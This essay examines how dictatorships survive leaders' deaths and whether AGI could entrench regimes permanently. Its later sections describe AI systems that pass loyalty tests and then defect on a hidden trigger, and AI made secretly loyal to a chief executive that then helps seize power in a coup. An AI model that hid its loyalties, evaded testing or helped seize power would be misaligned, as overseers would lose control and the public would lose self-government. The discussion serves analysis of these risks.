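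Among regimes that survived the first year, about 87% of those whose leader had died naturally lasted another four years, compared with about 74% of the rest. That gap is 13 percentage points, down from 44. Most of the difference arises in the first year, when the leader and the regime are often overthrown in the same event.

A fairer test of the danger would compare the year of a ruler's death with an ordinary year in a similar regime. Kokkonen and Sundell made this kind of comparison for European monarchies and found that successions after natural deaths substantially raised the risk of civil war. The two findings are compatible, because a ruler's death can be more dangerous than an ordinary year and still much less dangerous than a coup.

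### Why the elite closes ranks

When a dictator dies naturally in office, the people around him have mostly chosen to support him, or at least not to move against him, and they are still in their posts immediately after his death. According to a passage from the study quoted in Michigan State University's release *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), they therefore have "a strong incentive to converge on the selection of a successor".

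Suppose, for example, that five senior figures each received 10 a year under the old ruler, and each expects to keep 8 under any of the others. If they fight, the winner gets 25 and the losers get nothing. If their chances are equal, each gets 5 on average from fighting, so all five would rather serve a colleague than fight.

That agreement can fail in two ways. A contender who thinks his chance of winning is above about one in three will prefer to fight, because a third of 25 is more than 8. A general with loyal troops in the capital might well think so. The agreement also fails if the others don't trust the new leader to keep paying them. If they expect to keep only 4, a fight looks better to all of them. Everyone still has to settle on the same person, which is the coordination problem. Their shared interest in avoiding a war makes this easier but doesn't determine who should rule.

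Algeria's regime survived the death of its president through a compromise. Houari Boumediene died of a rare blood disease in 1978, after 13 years in power. *Dictator Demise Study* (Azinheira, 2019) gives his age at death as 46. The two obvious candidates to succeed him, the head of the ruling party and the foreign minister, each had enemies. The army instead picked one of its own senior officers, Chadli Bendjedid, whom most factions could accept.

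Long rule seems to make such bargains easier. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) argues that the longer a leader has been in power, the more likely officials are to share an understanding of the unwritten rules. It also reviews cases of long-serving leaders and finds that where the leader died in office, the elite had agreed on using force to keep him there. Karimov's security forces fired on protesters at Andijan in 2005, and Lansana Conté's did the same in Guinea in 2007.

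The 2016 study found that a leader's death is more dangerous for a regime after recent coups or protests, or when there is no strong party, politically active army or royal family that could settle the succession. Regimes collapsed after 22% of deaths in highly personalist dictatorships and after 6% in the others. The relative difference is large, but it rests on only about ten collapses in the first year. Even among the highly personalist regimes, nearly four in five survived.

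### Parties, sons and chosen successors

Barbara Geddes argued in 1999 that ruling parties hold together because all their factions do better in power than out of it. Members quarrel over policy and jobs, but the losers can expect to keep their careers and perhaps win the next quarrel. Beatriz Magaloni added in 2008 that a party makes a dictator's promises more believable. If the party controls appointments, an ambitious official can expect promotion in time even if the ruler dislikes him, so he has less reason to conspire. Both arguments apply to succession because the official's prospects no longer depend on one man's life.

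A party also has a committee that can meet and choose a successor. When Nguyen Phu Trong, the head of Vietnam's Communist Party, died in July 2024, the party's central committee elected To Lam to succeed him about two weeks later. Lam already held the state presidency and had built up his position as minister of public security, so insiders could foresee the result. The vote confirmed it, which is most of what a committee has to do to coordinate insiders behind one leader.

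A formal ruling party isn't enough for a regime to survive its leader's death. Guinea's first president, Sékou Touré, had a ruling party, a constitution and regular elections to a national assembly. He died in 1984 after emergency heart surgery, and the army took power before anyone had completed plans for the succession. It dissolved the party and the assembly and abolished the constitution. Lansana Conté, who led the coup, died in office in 2008. The agreement on repression that had protected him ended with his death, and within hours another group of officers seized power from his government.

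Family succession is another way for elites to coordinate. Brownlee found that elites in non-monarchical autocracies tended to accept the ruler's son when the ruler had come to power before the party and the party had never chosen a leader. Where a party had picked the ruler, its senior members expected to pick the next one. Officials who fear an open contest may see the son as the one candidate everyone already has in mind.

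Syria is the standard example of hereditary succession outside North Korea. Hafez al-Assad died on 10 June 2000, and parliament held an emergency session to lower the minimum age for a president from 40 to 34, the age of his son Bashar. Bashar ruled until rebels drove him out in December 2024. In Egypt, by contrast, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report that many observers think Hosni Mubarak's plan for his son Gamal to succeed him provoked elite unrest that helped bring about the 2011 revolution.

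Retiring and watching over a chosen successor does not help a leader much either. Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as president of Kazakhstan in 2019 after 29 years in power, endorsed Kassym-Jomart Tokayev and kept the chairmanship of the Security Council. In January 2022, during mass protests over fuel prices, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested Nazarbayev's allies, including the intelligence chief. The elite quickly declared loyalty to Tokayev. Nazarbayev's chosen successor had turned against him, an example of the crown-prince problem, but the regime survived.

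### North Korea

North Korea has a ruling party and a ruling family, and power there has passed from father to son twice. Kim Il Sung, who founded the state in 1948, began preparing his son Kim Jong Il in the early 1970s. The party's inner circle had accepted the son as successor by 1974, the public learned of his position at a party congress in 1980, and he became supreme commander of the army in 1991. By the time his father died of a heart attack in July 1994, Kim Jong Il had spent two decades placing his own people in the party and the army. Kim Il Sung had also sent another son, Kim Pyong Il, abroad as an ambassador, which kept him from gathering a following at home.

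The handover came after the collapse of the Soviet Union, the country's main supporter, and a famine in the following years killed at least several hundred thousand people. Even so, no faction moved against the heir. He never took the title of president, which a new constitution in 1998 reserved permanently for his dead father.

The next succession was much more hurried. Kim Jong Il had a stroke in 2008, and his son Kim Jong Un received his first important public posts only in September 2010. Fifteen months later Kim Jong Il died, and his son took charge while still in his twenties. The generals had good reasons not to push him aside, even though he had little experience and no record as a soldier. Any power struggle could have brought down the state, and if South Korea then absorbed the North, senior officials stood to lose their positions and possibly their freedom.

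The violence came after the handover. Kim Jong Un dismissed the army's chief of staff in 2012. In 2013 he executed Jang Song Thaek, his uncle by marriage and one of the men who had guided him into office. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim's exiled half-brother at Kuala Lumpur airport, a murder that South Korea and the United States blame on the North Korean government. By Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's measure, both successions were still complete successes.

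The Kims may have discovered something other dictators lack, but two successful successions are weak evidence for it. If every regime had an 87% chance of surviving a leader's death, 76% would survive two in a row. At 78%, the rate for personalist dictatorships, 61% would still survive both.

The Kims have also been less consistent in carrying out a predecessor's directives than in holding power. Reunifying Korea was one of Kim Il Sung's central aims, and Kim Jong Il built a large arch in Pyongyang to commemorate his father's proposals for it. In January 2024 Kim Jong Un renounced the goal, called South Korea the country's principal enemy and had the arch pulled down. That month, South Korea's intelligence service described his daughter, who now appears with him in public, as his most likely successor.

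### Iran and Venezuela in 2026

Iran recently faced a harsher test than a leader's natural death. On 28 February 2026, a US-Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei, who had been supreme leader since 1989, and other attacks killed many senior officials. About a week later, the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that appoints the supreme leader, confirmed his son Mojtaba. Vatanka (2026) points out in *Iran, Mojtaba and the future of the Islamic Republic* that this was the first time the position had passed from father to son since the 1979 revolution.

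According to Iran International's *A wartime succession in Iran*, the assembly had chosen a successor within three days, under pressure from the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the regime. ORF Middle East's *Why regime change in Iran is difficult* attributes the speed to the regime's structure. Guards, clergy and state officials all depend on the same network of money and jobs, and they had already bent the religious rules in 1989 to get a successor quickly.

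Mojtaba Khamenei had never held a government post. The strike injured him, and he has not appeared in public or in a recording since. He communicates in writing or through deputies. When Iran held the main funeral ceremonies for his father in the summer, he sent no message. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) described how Iranians were left guessing about his plans.

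Observers have disagreed about who was ruling Iran. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported in July that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions and that Mojtaba's power was unclear. The Iran analyst Raz Zimmt told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Mojtaba was making the strategic decisions himself and that the group answered to him. Zimmt's account looks better now, because in August Mojtaba chose Mohsen Rezaei, a hardliner who commanded the Guards in the 1980s, to run the Supreme National Security Council, and Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, judges that Mojtaba is consolidating power.

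The regime has also kept its direction so far, despite losing its leader and much of its command in a day. The dozen messages Mojtaba had issued by June repeated his father's confrontational line, as Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei* notes, and on 30 November Rezaei insisted that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington met Iran's conditions. But the killing falls outside the 2016 study, which covers only natural deaths, and a foreign attack gives an elite an unusually strong reason to stick together. Only nine months have passed since the killing, less than the study's shorter test of one year.

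Venezuela's leader lost power the same winter, with almost the opposite result to Iran's. US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. An analysis from the University of Wollongong calls the outcome "New leader, same system", because the military and police stayed in place and Rodríguez could take them over. She was still in office at the end of October. MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026) reported that she had promised elections without setting a date and called herself the right person to lead the transition.

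Policy, however, has changed completely. Maduro, his predecessor Hugo Chávez and Rodríguez herself had warned for years that the United States would use force to take control of Venezuela's oil. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the oil industry has opened to private capital and that the Trump administration oversees oil sales and administers the revenue. The ruling group survived by giving up the hostility to Washington that had defined it, and Chávez would hardly have regarded this as the survival of his project. The regime's rules have arguably changed too, since a foreign government now has so much influence over policy.

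### Which rulers die in office

Rulers in the 2016 study who died in office had held power for an average of 16 years, more than twice as long as those who left in other ways. Leaders with unreliable armies or disloyal ministers tend to fall early, so they seldom die in office. In *A very grim portrait* (2023), an interview with the news site Meduza, Frantz said that the first years of personalist rule are often unstable because the ruler has not yet purged his rivals or protected himself against coups. The 87% figure therefore mostly describes regimes that had already survived these early threats. It would be a mistake to apply it to a new regime whose founder dies in his third year in power.

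Kendall-Taylor and Frantz give a sense of how strong this selection is in their study of 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, between 1992 and 2019. Of the leaders who lasted twenty years or more, 31% died in office. The share was 40% among personalist leaders who lasted that long, and 50% among those who were also 65 or older.

Selection also excludes some succession crises altogether. The 2016 study put Zimbabwe at elevated risk of instability if Robert Mugabe, then 92, died in office. Instead, the army removed him in November 2017 because he seemed to be clearing the way for his wife, Grace, to succeed him. This was a struggle over the succession, but a data set would record it as a forced exit because Mugabe was still alive. If Mubarak's plans for his son contributed to his fall, Egypt is another case. A count of natural deaths leaves out every succession crisis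 that forced a leader out before he died, which is the kind that theories about ageing rulers and impatient heirs predict.

Counting every long-serving ruler who left power, however they left, avoids this problem and gives a much lower survival rate. A year after the exit of leaders with at least twenty years in power, the same regime was in place in 45% of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31%, and a democracy had in 24%. These figures have the opposite fault, since they include uprisings that had nothing to do with succession. The risk that succession itself poses to an entrenched regime probably lies between the two sets of numbers, and nobody has yet measured it well.

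A year is also a short time. Yugoslavia outlasted Tito by about a decade, so it would pass both the one-year and five-year tests. A longer window would include more such collapses, but also more with other causes. Bashar al-Assad fell 24 years after his father died, following more than a decade of civil war, and it would be odd to blame his fall on the handover of 2000.

A regime can also survive a succession but change direction, which a count of surviving regimes does not show. Uzbekistan is a success in the study's terms, yet Mirziyoyev freed the currency, repaired relations with neighbouring countries, and in 2018 dismissed the security chief, who had been one of the most powerful men under Karimov. He did all this without giving up authoritarian rule. In the 2022 data, repression tended to ease in the five years after a leader's exit, especially where the leader had ruled for twenty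 years or more. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that this may be a return to normal, because long-serving rulers become more repressive towards the end. If so, a successor who only returned to the regime's earlier level of repression would look like a reformer.

### If dictators did not age

If deaths in office rarely bring down a regime, abolishing them might change little. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, tried to estimate the effect and described his result to 80,000 Hours in 2018. He fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a form of survival analysis, to a database of political leaders. The model starts from a baseline risk that varies with time in office and multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic, such as age. One can then hold the ruler's age fixed to estimate what would happen if it never increased.

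Authoritarian rulers who did not age would hold power for about four years longer than the current average of about twelve. The gain is small because relatively few dictators die of natural causes while in power. The risk of losing power is high at first, while a new ruler has many enemies around him, and falls as he gets rid of them. It slowly rises again later, and only part of that increase comes from ageing. Sandberg said that most dictators lose power to the frightening people they surround themselves with, who would still be there even if the ruler did not age.

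Stalin hoped to extend his own life. Caplan estimated an 80% chance that an undying Stalin would still be ruling Russia, according to the introduction to 80,000 Hours' (2018) interview with Sandberg, who disagreed.

The two estimates are far apart when expressed as annual risks. Stalin died in 1953, so he would have needed to stay in power for another 65 years. An 80% chance of doing so implies that his risk of losing power was about a third of one per cent a year. A ruler who lasts 16 years on average faces a risk of about 6% a year, assuming the risk is constant, and has under a 2% chance of lasting 65 years.

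Yet both men could be right, because Sandberg's number is an average and Caplan's is about an extreme case. In a group of a hundred undying dictators, 98 might last 12 years on average, while the other two are as secure as Caplan's Stalin. If their chance of losing power is a third of one per cent a year, those two would last nearly 300 years each on average, but the group's average would be less than 18 years. Somebody who looked only at the group's average would miss those two and conclude that immortality makes little difference to dictatorship.

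Critics of Sandberg's reassurance similarly argue that the few longest-lasting tyrants matter more than the typical one. If perhaps 2% of dictators could work out how to hold a country for a thousand years, they suppose, the average reign would rise by about 20 years, much more than he found. He could not have found this in his data, because every ruler in them was mortal. The model extrapolates how a 200-year-old dictator would fare from the careers of men who died before 100.

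Caplan's 80% still seems too high. Even among personalist leaders over 65 with at least twenty years in power, half left office alive, and they did so within a normal lifetime. Stalin was more secure than most of them, having killed nearly everyone who could have challenged him, but he would still have had to survive every war, accident and assassination attempt for 65 years. It is much easier to believe that some undying tyrant would last for centuries than that any particular one would.

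### Ten successions in a row

A regime with mortal rulers needs a long series of successful handovers to last a very long time. If it has the same independent chance *p* of surviving each ruler's death in office, its chance of surviving *n* deaths is *p*ⁿ. At 87% per death, a regime has about a 50% chance of surviving five deaths and a 25% chance of surviving ten, which would span 160 years if each reign lasted 16 years. At 98% per death, it would have an 82% chance of surviving all ten.

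Most regimes survive their leaders, but succession may still be their main weakness. A founder who wants his regime to last for centuries has good reason to worry, because even a small risk of collapse at each succession adds up over many successions.

The calculation is only an illustration. It leaves out all the other ways regimes fall, including those that happen between one leader's death and the next. It also counts a regime as safe once it has lasted a year after a death. At the five-year survival rate of 76%, only 25% of regimes would survive five deaths, though some of the failures reflected in the 76% rate had nothing to do with the succession.

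It also assumes, wrongly, that all regimes are alike and that one handover has no effect on the next. At the study's separate rates, a regime with strong institutions would have a 54% chance of surviving the deaths of ten leaders, and a highly personalist one about 8%. Weak regimes fall early, so a regime that has already survived several successions is probably safer than average. But Kendall-Taylor and Frantz observe that many successors of personalist leaders have been less skilful than the men they replaced, so the risk could grow with each generation.

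Finally, the calculation covers only the regime's survival, not whether its leaders keep to the founder's directive. Suppose, for illustration, that each new leader has a 90% chance of keeping to it. If the regime has an 87% chance of surviving each leader's death, the chance that both the regime and the directive survive ten deaths is about 9%.

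## The view that AI would remove the weakness

A founder's chances would be much better if something that does not die could carry out his directive, and on this view AI could. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case for this, and *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), restates and extends the argument. Both works examine how far people living now could determine the distant future, and treat succession as one obstacle among several.

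Finnveden and colleagues also describe the obstacle more narrowly than Herz or Tullock did. They see the succession problem as the possibility that a new leader may have different views about how to run things. That covers Juan Carlos and Deng, who changed their regimes' direction, but not the coordination problem or the crown-prince problem. The claim that AI would remove those two problems is therefore partly an inference from what Finnveden and colleagues say about coups.

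### What the argument assumes

The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and does not require anything more intelligent. Finnveden and colleagues do not expect lasting institutions to be possible as soon as AGI exists, because developers may need more time to make the AI stable enough.

AI that only watches people would not remove the weakness. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that autocrats with great powers of AI surveillance still rely on people to use force, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. An AI that detects a plot is little use to a ruler if the officers he sends to arrest the plotters have joined them.

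The AI must also be aligned, meaning it pursues the aims its makers intended. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues think a founder would need to solve only an easier version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and a regime without rivals could check it with slow, expensive methods, since it could ban any faster AI that competitors might build. The AI's aims would also not have to match the founder's exactly, because a founder might prefer one imperfect handover to an AI over a long series of imperfect handovers between people.

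Suppose a founder has an 80% chance of giving an AI the right aims, which then never change, while each human leader has a 90% chance of keeping to the founder's directive. The chance that every human leader keeps to it is 81% over two successions, slightly better than the AI's 80%, but it falls to 73% over three and 35% over ten. This comparison depends on the AI's aims never changing, which is the most disputed part of the argument.

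Finnveden and colleagues think that if nobody solves even the easier problem before AGI is in wide use, AI systems with unintended aims would probably end up ruling. The founder would still lose control, but to those systems.

Finally, the regime must have no serious rival. Finnveden and colleagues imagine most of the world's economic and military powers setting up an institution and letting it defend itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes two ways a global government could arise. One country or coalition could become much stronger than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger global governance to cope with very rapid technological change. MacAskill thinks a single country could use the same methods at home, but the result would last indefinitely only if that country came to dominate the world or could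 keep its share of power.

Finnveden and colleagues therefore argue that an institution could pursue almost any chosen aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They mainly claim that this would be possible, and they accept that few people might want to build an institution whose aims they could not later change.

### Preserving directives

The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to replace Egypt's many gods with the sun disc, Aten. He had the names of other gods erased and gave his own monuments names that promised they would stand forever. After his death the old religion gradually returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. Finnveden and colleagues cite him as a ruler who might have prevented this if he had been able to enforce his wishes.

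A ruler can leave written instructions, but they cannot cover questions the ruler did not foresee. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a new technology, because they did not record enough of their views. An AGI could discuss its instructions at length with the founders, including how they would want them to apply in unusual cases. It could also store detailed information about the founders and use it to predict their answers to later questions.

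MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use an AGI to preserve a constitution. It would train the AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then give the AGI the power to do so, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police AI to obey the constitution and accept the AGI's ruling in a dispute. The regime would store copies of the AGI in many places to protect it from destruction. As the working systems learned and changed, the regime would reload the original to check that they still had the right aims. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving the job to the Supreme Court.

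Storing the AGI accurately is the easy part. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that a majority are wrong is about three in a million with three copies and about one in 100 million with five. An earthquake or a meteor can destroy every copy in one building, so the regime would also have to keep the copies far apart.

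Accurate storage does not prevent value drift, a gradual change in the aims that a person, institution or AI system acts on. An AI that works in the world has to keep learning. If its aims are mixed up with the rest of what it knows, as they seem to be in people, new experience could change them without any hardware error.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. To decide whether to allow a medical technology its founders never imagined, for example, a regime could start several fresh copies of the original AGI, brief them in different ways, and have them discuss the question. For routine jobs, it could frequently reset its AI workers to a tested state. Some jobs require years of accumulated knowledge, which a reset would erase, so other systems with less exposure to new information would supervise the AIs doing them and block any disastrous action.

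If the copies still could not agree, a cautious regime could choose a safe second-best answer and keep its AI from considering the question further. At the extreme, it could forbid any philosophy that might change the AI's aims, or stop technological progress so that few new questions arose.

These methods are meant to prevent a peaceful change of direction. Spain shows why the AI would need to understand a founder's purpose as well as his laws. Franco's parliament passed the reform that abolished that parliament, so an AI that enforced only the wording of his laws might have let the reform through. An AI that knew what Franco wanted would have blocked the reform, if it could overrule the king and the parliament.

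80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* suggests that a dictator could direct an advanced AI to keep pursuing his goals after his death, and give it full control of the state's military, surveillance and cybersecurity resources. Without that control, the surviving generals could ignore his instructions, however well the AI preserved them.

### Running the administration

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a dictator would no longer need a coalition of human supporters if AI that followed his commands ran the state and put down uprisings. They also think a regime could make AI supporters permanently loyal much more easily than human ones. The regime could take a snapshot of a loyal system and keep replacing its AI workforce with new copies.

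Finnveden and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rebellion. In the first, the army or the security forces launch a coup or let one happen, which aligned AI in their place would prevent. In the second, people rebel even though the state's supporters oppose them, and this would fail if the regime were strong enough. AI workers would also produce the energy and goods the regime needs, so people could not bring it down just by refusing to work and would have to attack it.

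The consequences for succession are a fairly direct inference. The coordination problem is dangerous because rival generals can gather troops. If no general has troops who would follow him, none has much to fear from the others. After Alexander's death, Ptolemy could defy the regent because he had Egypt's soldiers and taxes. A governor whose soldiers and tax collectors were AI systems that obeyed only the central government could not have done the same.

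The crown-prince problem would shrink for a similar reason. An heir's followers are much less useful to him if they do not control the army or the ministries. AI forces could also provide the protection that, in Zhou's model, makes his inheritance safer without improving his chances in a coup. Suppose the heir has a 20% chance of winning a coup and a 30% chance of inheriting peacefully. If AI forces reliably enforced the succession, his inheritance could become certain while his chance of winning a coup stayed at 20% or fell, so he would have little reason to attempt one.

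A dominant regime could also use AI to watch people who might plot against it. Finnveden and colleagues noted that renting eight advanced chips, which together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, one AI watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. Watching all eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output in 2022.

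They expect this to become affordable because computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and because AGI could make the world much richer. After ten years, the bill would be about $2.3 trillion at the fastest rate, but more than the world's 2022 output at the slowest. A regime worried only about succession could spend much less. Watching its thousand most powerful people would have cost about $88 million a year even at 2022 prices, if a suitable AI had existed.

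AI forces would still need a rule for whom to obey when the ruler died. If they obeyed him personally, his death would leave them without a commander. If they obeyed whoever held his office, somebody would have to decide who that was.

### Choosing successors

AI could help choose a successor by testing the candidates, certifying one of them and enforcing the choice. Finnveden and colleagues describe the testing in detail, but only for AI systems. Even a regime run by AI would need such tests, because a newer AI system that replaced an older one could have different aims, just as a new king could.

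The existing AI systems would test a proposed replacement in simulated situations, especially crises in which betrayal would do the most harm. If they were at least as capable as the candidate, they could find and remove any clue that would let it recognize the test. If the candidate were only slightly more capable than they were, they could run many copies of themselves on more powerful hardware to check each of its decisions.

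A disloyal system could still pass its tests by behaving well until it met a situation the testers could not create. For example, it could wait until it saw the prime factors of a certain huge number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system whenever it meets something so unusual, or examining its internal computations for hidden intentions. They think it more likely than not that a determined institution could eventually build AGI that it understood well enough to do this.

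Human heirs would be much harder to test. Investigators could hold thousands of separate conversations with digital copies of a person, but they cannot restart a living person for each one. The closest equivalent for people is lie detection. 80,000 Hours warns that better lie detection could help a totalitarian regime avoid hiring, or remove, anyone who is not a true believer. Such a test might have exposed Juan Carlos if he already meant to dismantle Franco's system when he promised to keep it, but not if he decided to do so later.

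A regime might try to design its successors instead. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks people will probably be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator might then have subjects designed to support him sincerely, and he would not need to spy on them. The same technique could in principle produce an heir who wanted exactly what the founder wanted.

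Having an AGI certify and enforce the choice of a human ruler would extend MacAskill's constitution, under which the AGI settles disputes and the armed forces obey its rulings. In the Mongol dispute of 1260, an AGI trained on Genghis Khan's wishes could have declared one of the two rival elections valid. If it had also controlled the armies, the losing brother could not have fought on.

AI might remove the trade-off between the coordination problem and the crown-prince problem. China's Yongzheng emperor tried to avoid it in 1723 by sealing his heir's name in a box in the palace. This method worked only as long as the courtiers who opened the box accepted the name inside. An AI that controlled the army could keep the name secret until the ruler died and then install the heir without the courtiers' consent.

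### A copied ruler and an ageless one

A regime could avoid choosing a successor if its ruler never left. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to upload his mind to a computer or train an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. Stalin could then have continued indefinitely and made as many copies of himself as he liked. Every member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, could have been one of these copies, and so could everyone in the police and the army. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely unless outsiders interfered.

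A committee of copies of Stalin would agree about policy but might still fight over power, as his real colleagues did. Finnveden and colleagues warn that people's goals are partly self-centred. Two copies of a person who wants to be happy each want their own happiness, so they can conflict. Stalin wanted to rule and was deeply suspicious of anyone who might replace him. If the copies were accurate, each would want to rule and would know how ruthless the others were.

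An AGI that shared Stalin's directive but not his personal ambition would be a safer choice. Finnveden and colleagues also prefer purpose-built AI to copies of human brains, because they expect it to give its makers more control over its aims and to arrive sooner.

Extending the ruler's biological life would do less to remove the weakness. A ruler who did not age would still have only one body, which an assassin could destroy, and he would still need human supporters unless AI had already replaced them. Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would give dictators only about four more years in power does not cover a ruler who exists in thousands of copies or whose army is made of machines.

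Longer life could make the crown-prince problem worse. The 30-year-old heir in the earlier example could wait for the ruler to die. If the ruler never aged, the heir might gain nothing by waiting. Even a coup with a small chance of success would then look better, so the ruler would be wise not to have an heir.

A ruler who lived for centuries might also change his mind. MacAskill thinks people may eventually be able to alter their own beliefs and preferences precisely, which would let a ruler permanently commit himself to his own directive. He adds that longer lives would give the powerful a selfish motive for entrenchment, because rulers who expected to live for centuries would want to secure the regime for themselves even if they didn't care what happened after their deaths.

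### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could start without all these methods. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, and use those 20 to secure a further 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and argues that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

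Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar process, in which a regime first secures itself for a few decades and then gradually extends that security to a few hundred years. Spreading the work out lets the regime pay for it gradually and learn from experience. The founders can also put off deciding exactly what they want to make permanent.

If each stage of the process has a 90% chance of success, a regime has a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take more than 10,000 years, but it would still almost certainly fall eventually. It could last forever only if the risk of failure shrank quickly enough from one stage to the next. If that risk started at 10% and halved at each stage, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never failing.

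Human leaders would also age. Those who were 50 at the start would be 80 after the first two stages, with 40 more years to secure. By then they would need either much longer lives or a reliable way to hand over power. Escape velocity therefore gives a regime perhaps 30 years to solve the succession problem, but does not solve it by itself.

MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may already have started such a process. Their constitution has helped to preserve liberal values for some 250 years "in modified but recognisable form". If the United States won the race to build superintelligent AI, and AI then enforced institutions based on those values, the founders' influence could last far longer. So far, though, those values have survived dozens of changes of president without AI enforcing them, and Americans have been able to amend the constitution during that time.

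*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) also gives a benign version. The country that led in AI could invite every other country to a one-month convention on a constitution for the world. The delegates might adopt temporary rules for a year and then renegotiate, so that they had as long as they needed to think. A reader, Jacob Watts, replied that this too could be a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. He also objected that the original version seems to hold the leaders' motives constant while their power grows. A regime that changed leaders between stages could not assume that their motives would stay the same.

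### What the proponents doubt

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing information and defending a dominant institution solid, but are less sure that people can align AGI and prevent value drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but admit that they have no arguments that "knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift". Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

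They are most confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. A regime that gave up economic growth and new technology would meet few situations its founders had not foreseen. A global AI authority could hardly stagnate in this way without also stopping the development of the AI it was meant to control.

Careful reasoning might also lead very different AI systems towards similar moral conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues do not rule this out. If it happened, a regime could preserve an unusual directive only by forbidding its AI to think about certain questions.

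A directive can also contain aims that later conflict. Suppose an institution has to keep its power, obey the population and avoid interfering with people's opinions. If a new technology led most people to want to replace it, the institution would have to sacrifice one of these aims, and perfect memory of the founders' wishes would not necessarily show which one to sacrifice. The institution might also be vulnerable to attack. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure about cybersecurity, because a single attack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised.

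How likely anyone is to try this is still an open question. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely, though he is not confident, that events in our lifetimes will permanently shape the future, but he is more interested in whether values survive than in whether a particular ruler or regime does. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that a totalitarian regime will entrench itself with AI at below 1% over roughly the next century. It roughly estimates that even a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to use it would have only a 5% chance of success, partly because the rest of the world would resist.

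## The view that AI would only move the struggle for power

Even if an AI army is loyal, somebody has to decide whom it obeys. If AI runs the army and the ministries, whoever can change its instructions commands both, whatever their title. Ambitious people might then fight over access to the AI as they once fought over the throne. No single writer makes the whole argument. Parts of it come from research on coups, the disputes that followed the deaths of Lenin and Mao, and the work of the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Robin Hanson.

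### Control of the AI as the new prize

Power has often moved away from the highest office. When the Soviet Communist Party made Stalin its General Secretary in 1922, the job looked like routine administration, and Lenin headed the government. But the General Secretary's staff assigned officials to posts across the country. Those officials influenced who went to party congresses, and the congresses elected the Central Committee. Within a few years the General Secretary had more power than the head of government.

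An AI that ran a state could create several such posts. One person might give it orders, a second might be able to retrain it, and a third might control the data centres and so be able to switch it off. The power to switch it off is only a veto, though a valuable one in a crisis. The power to retrain it is probably the most important, because whoever holds it can change whose orders the AI obeys.

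Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how people might compete for this control. The three consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. In one scenario, a military under pressure from a rival quickly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority if the two conflict. The head of state may then be able to use the robots to stage a coup.

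In another scenario, a company's chief executive has replaced his staff with AI that obeys only him. He tells it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to the next. Eventually a military buys robots that run on AI developed from these systems. The robots pass their security tests and then seize power for him. He might not need many, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

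Secret loyalties would make the crown-prince problem harder to manage. A ruler can usually see an heir's following grow, as Elizabeth I did, because courtiers and officers must show the heir some favour to earn his gratitude. An heir who had tampered with the army's AI would have no visible followers. In the terms of Zhou's model, his power relative to the ruler's could rise without the ruler noticing, and a ruler who knew this was possible might dismiss an innocent heir to be safe.

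Solving the alignment problem would not prevent any of this, because an AI's makers may intend to rule.

The best reply is that the fight might happen only once. Forethought points out that a successful plotter could then replace even his loyal supporters with AI, which would make him more secure than any earlier dictator. This reply is good for as long as he lives. If he later gives somebody else the means to control the AI, he creates a crown prince who could use it against him. If he gives them to nobody, his death starts a search for them, and the first person to find them will command the army.

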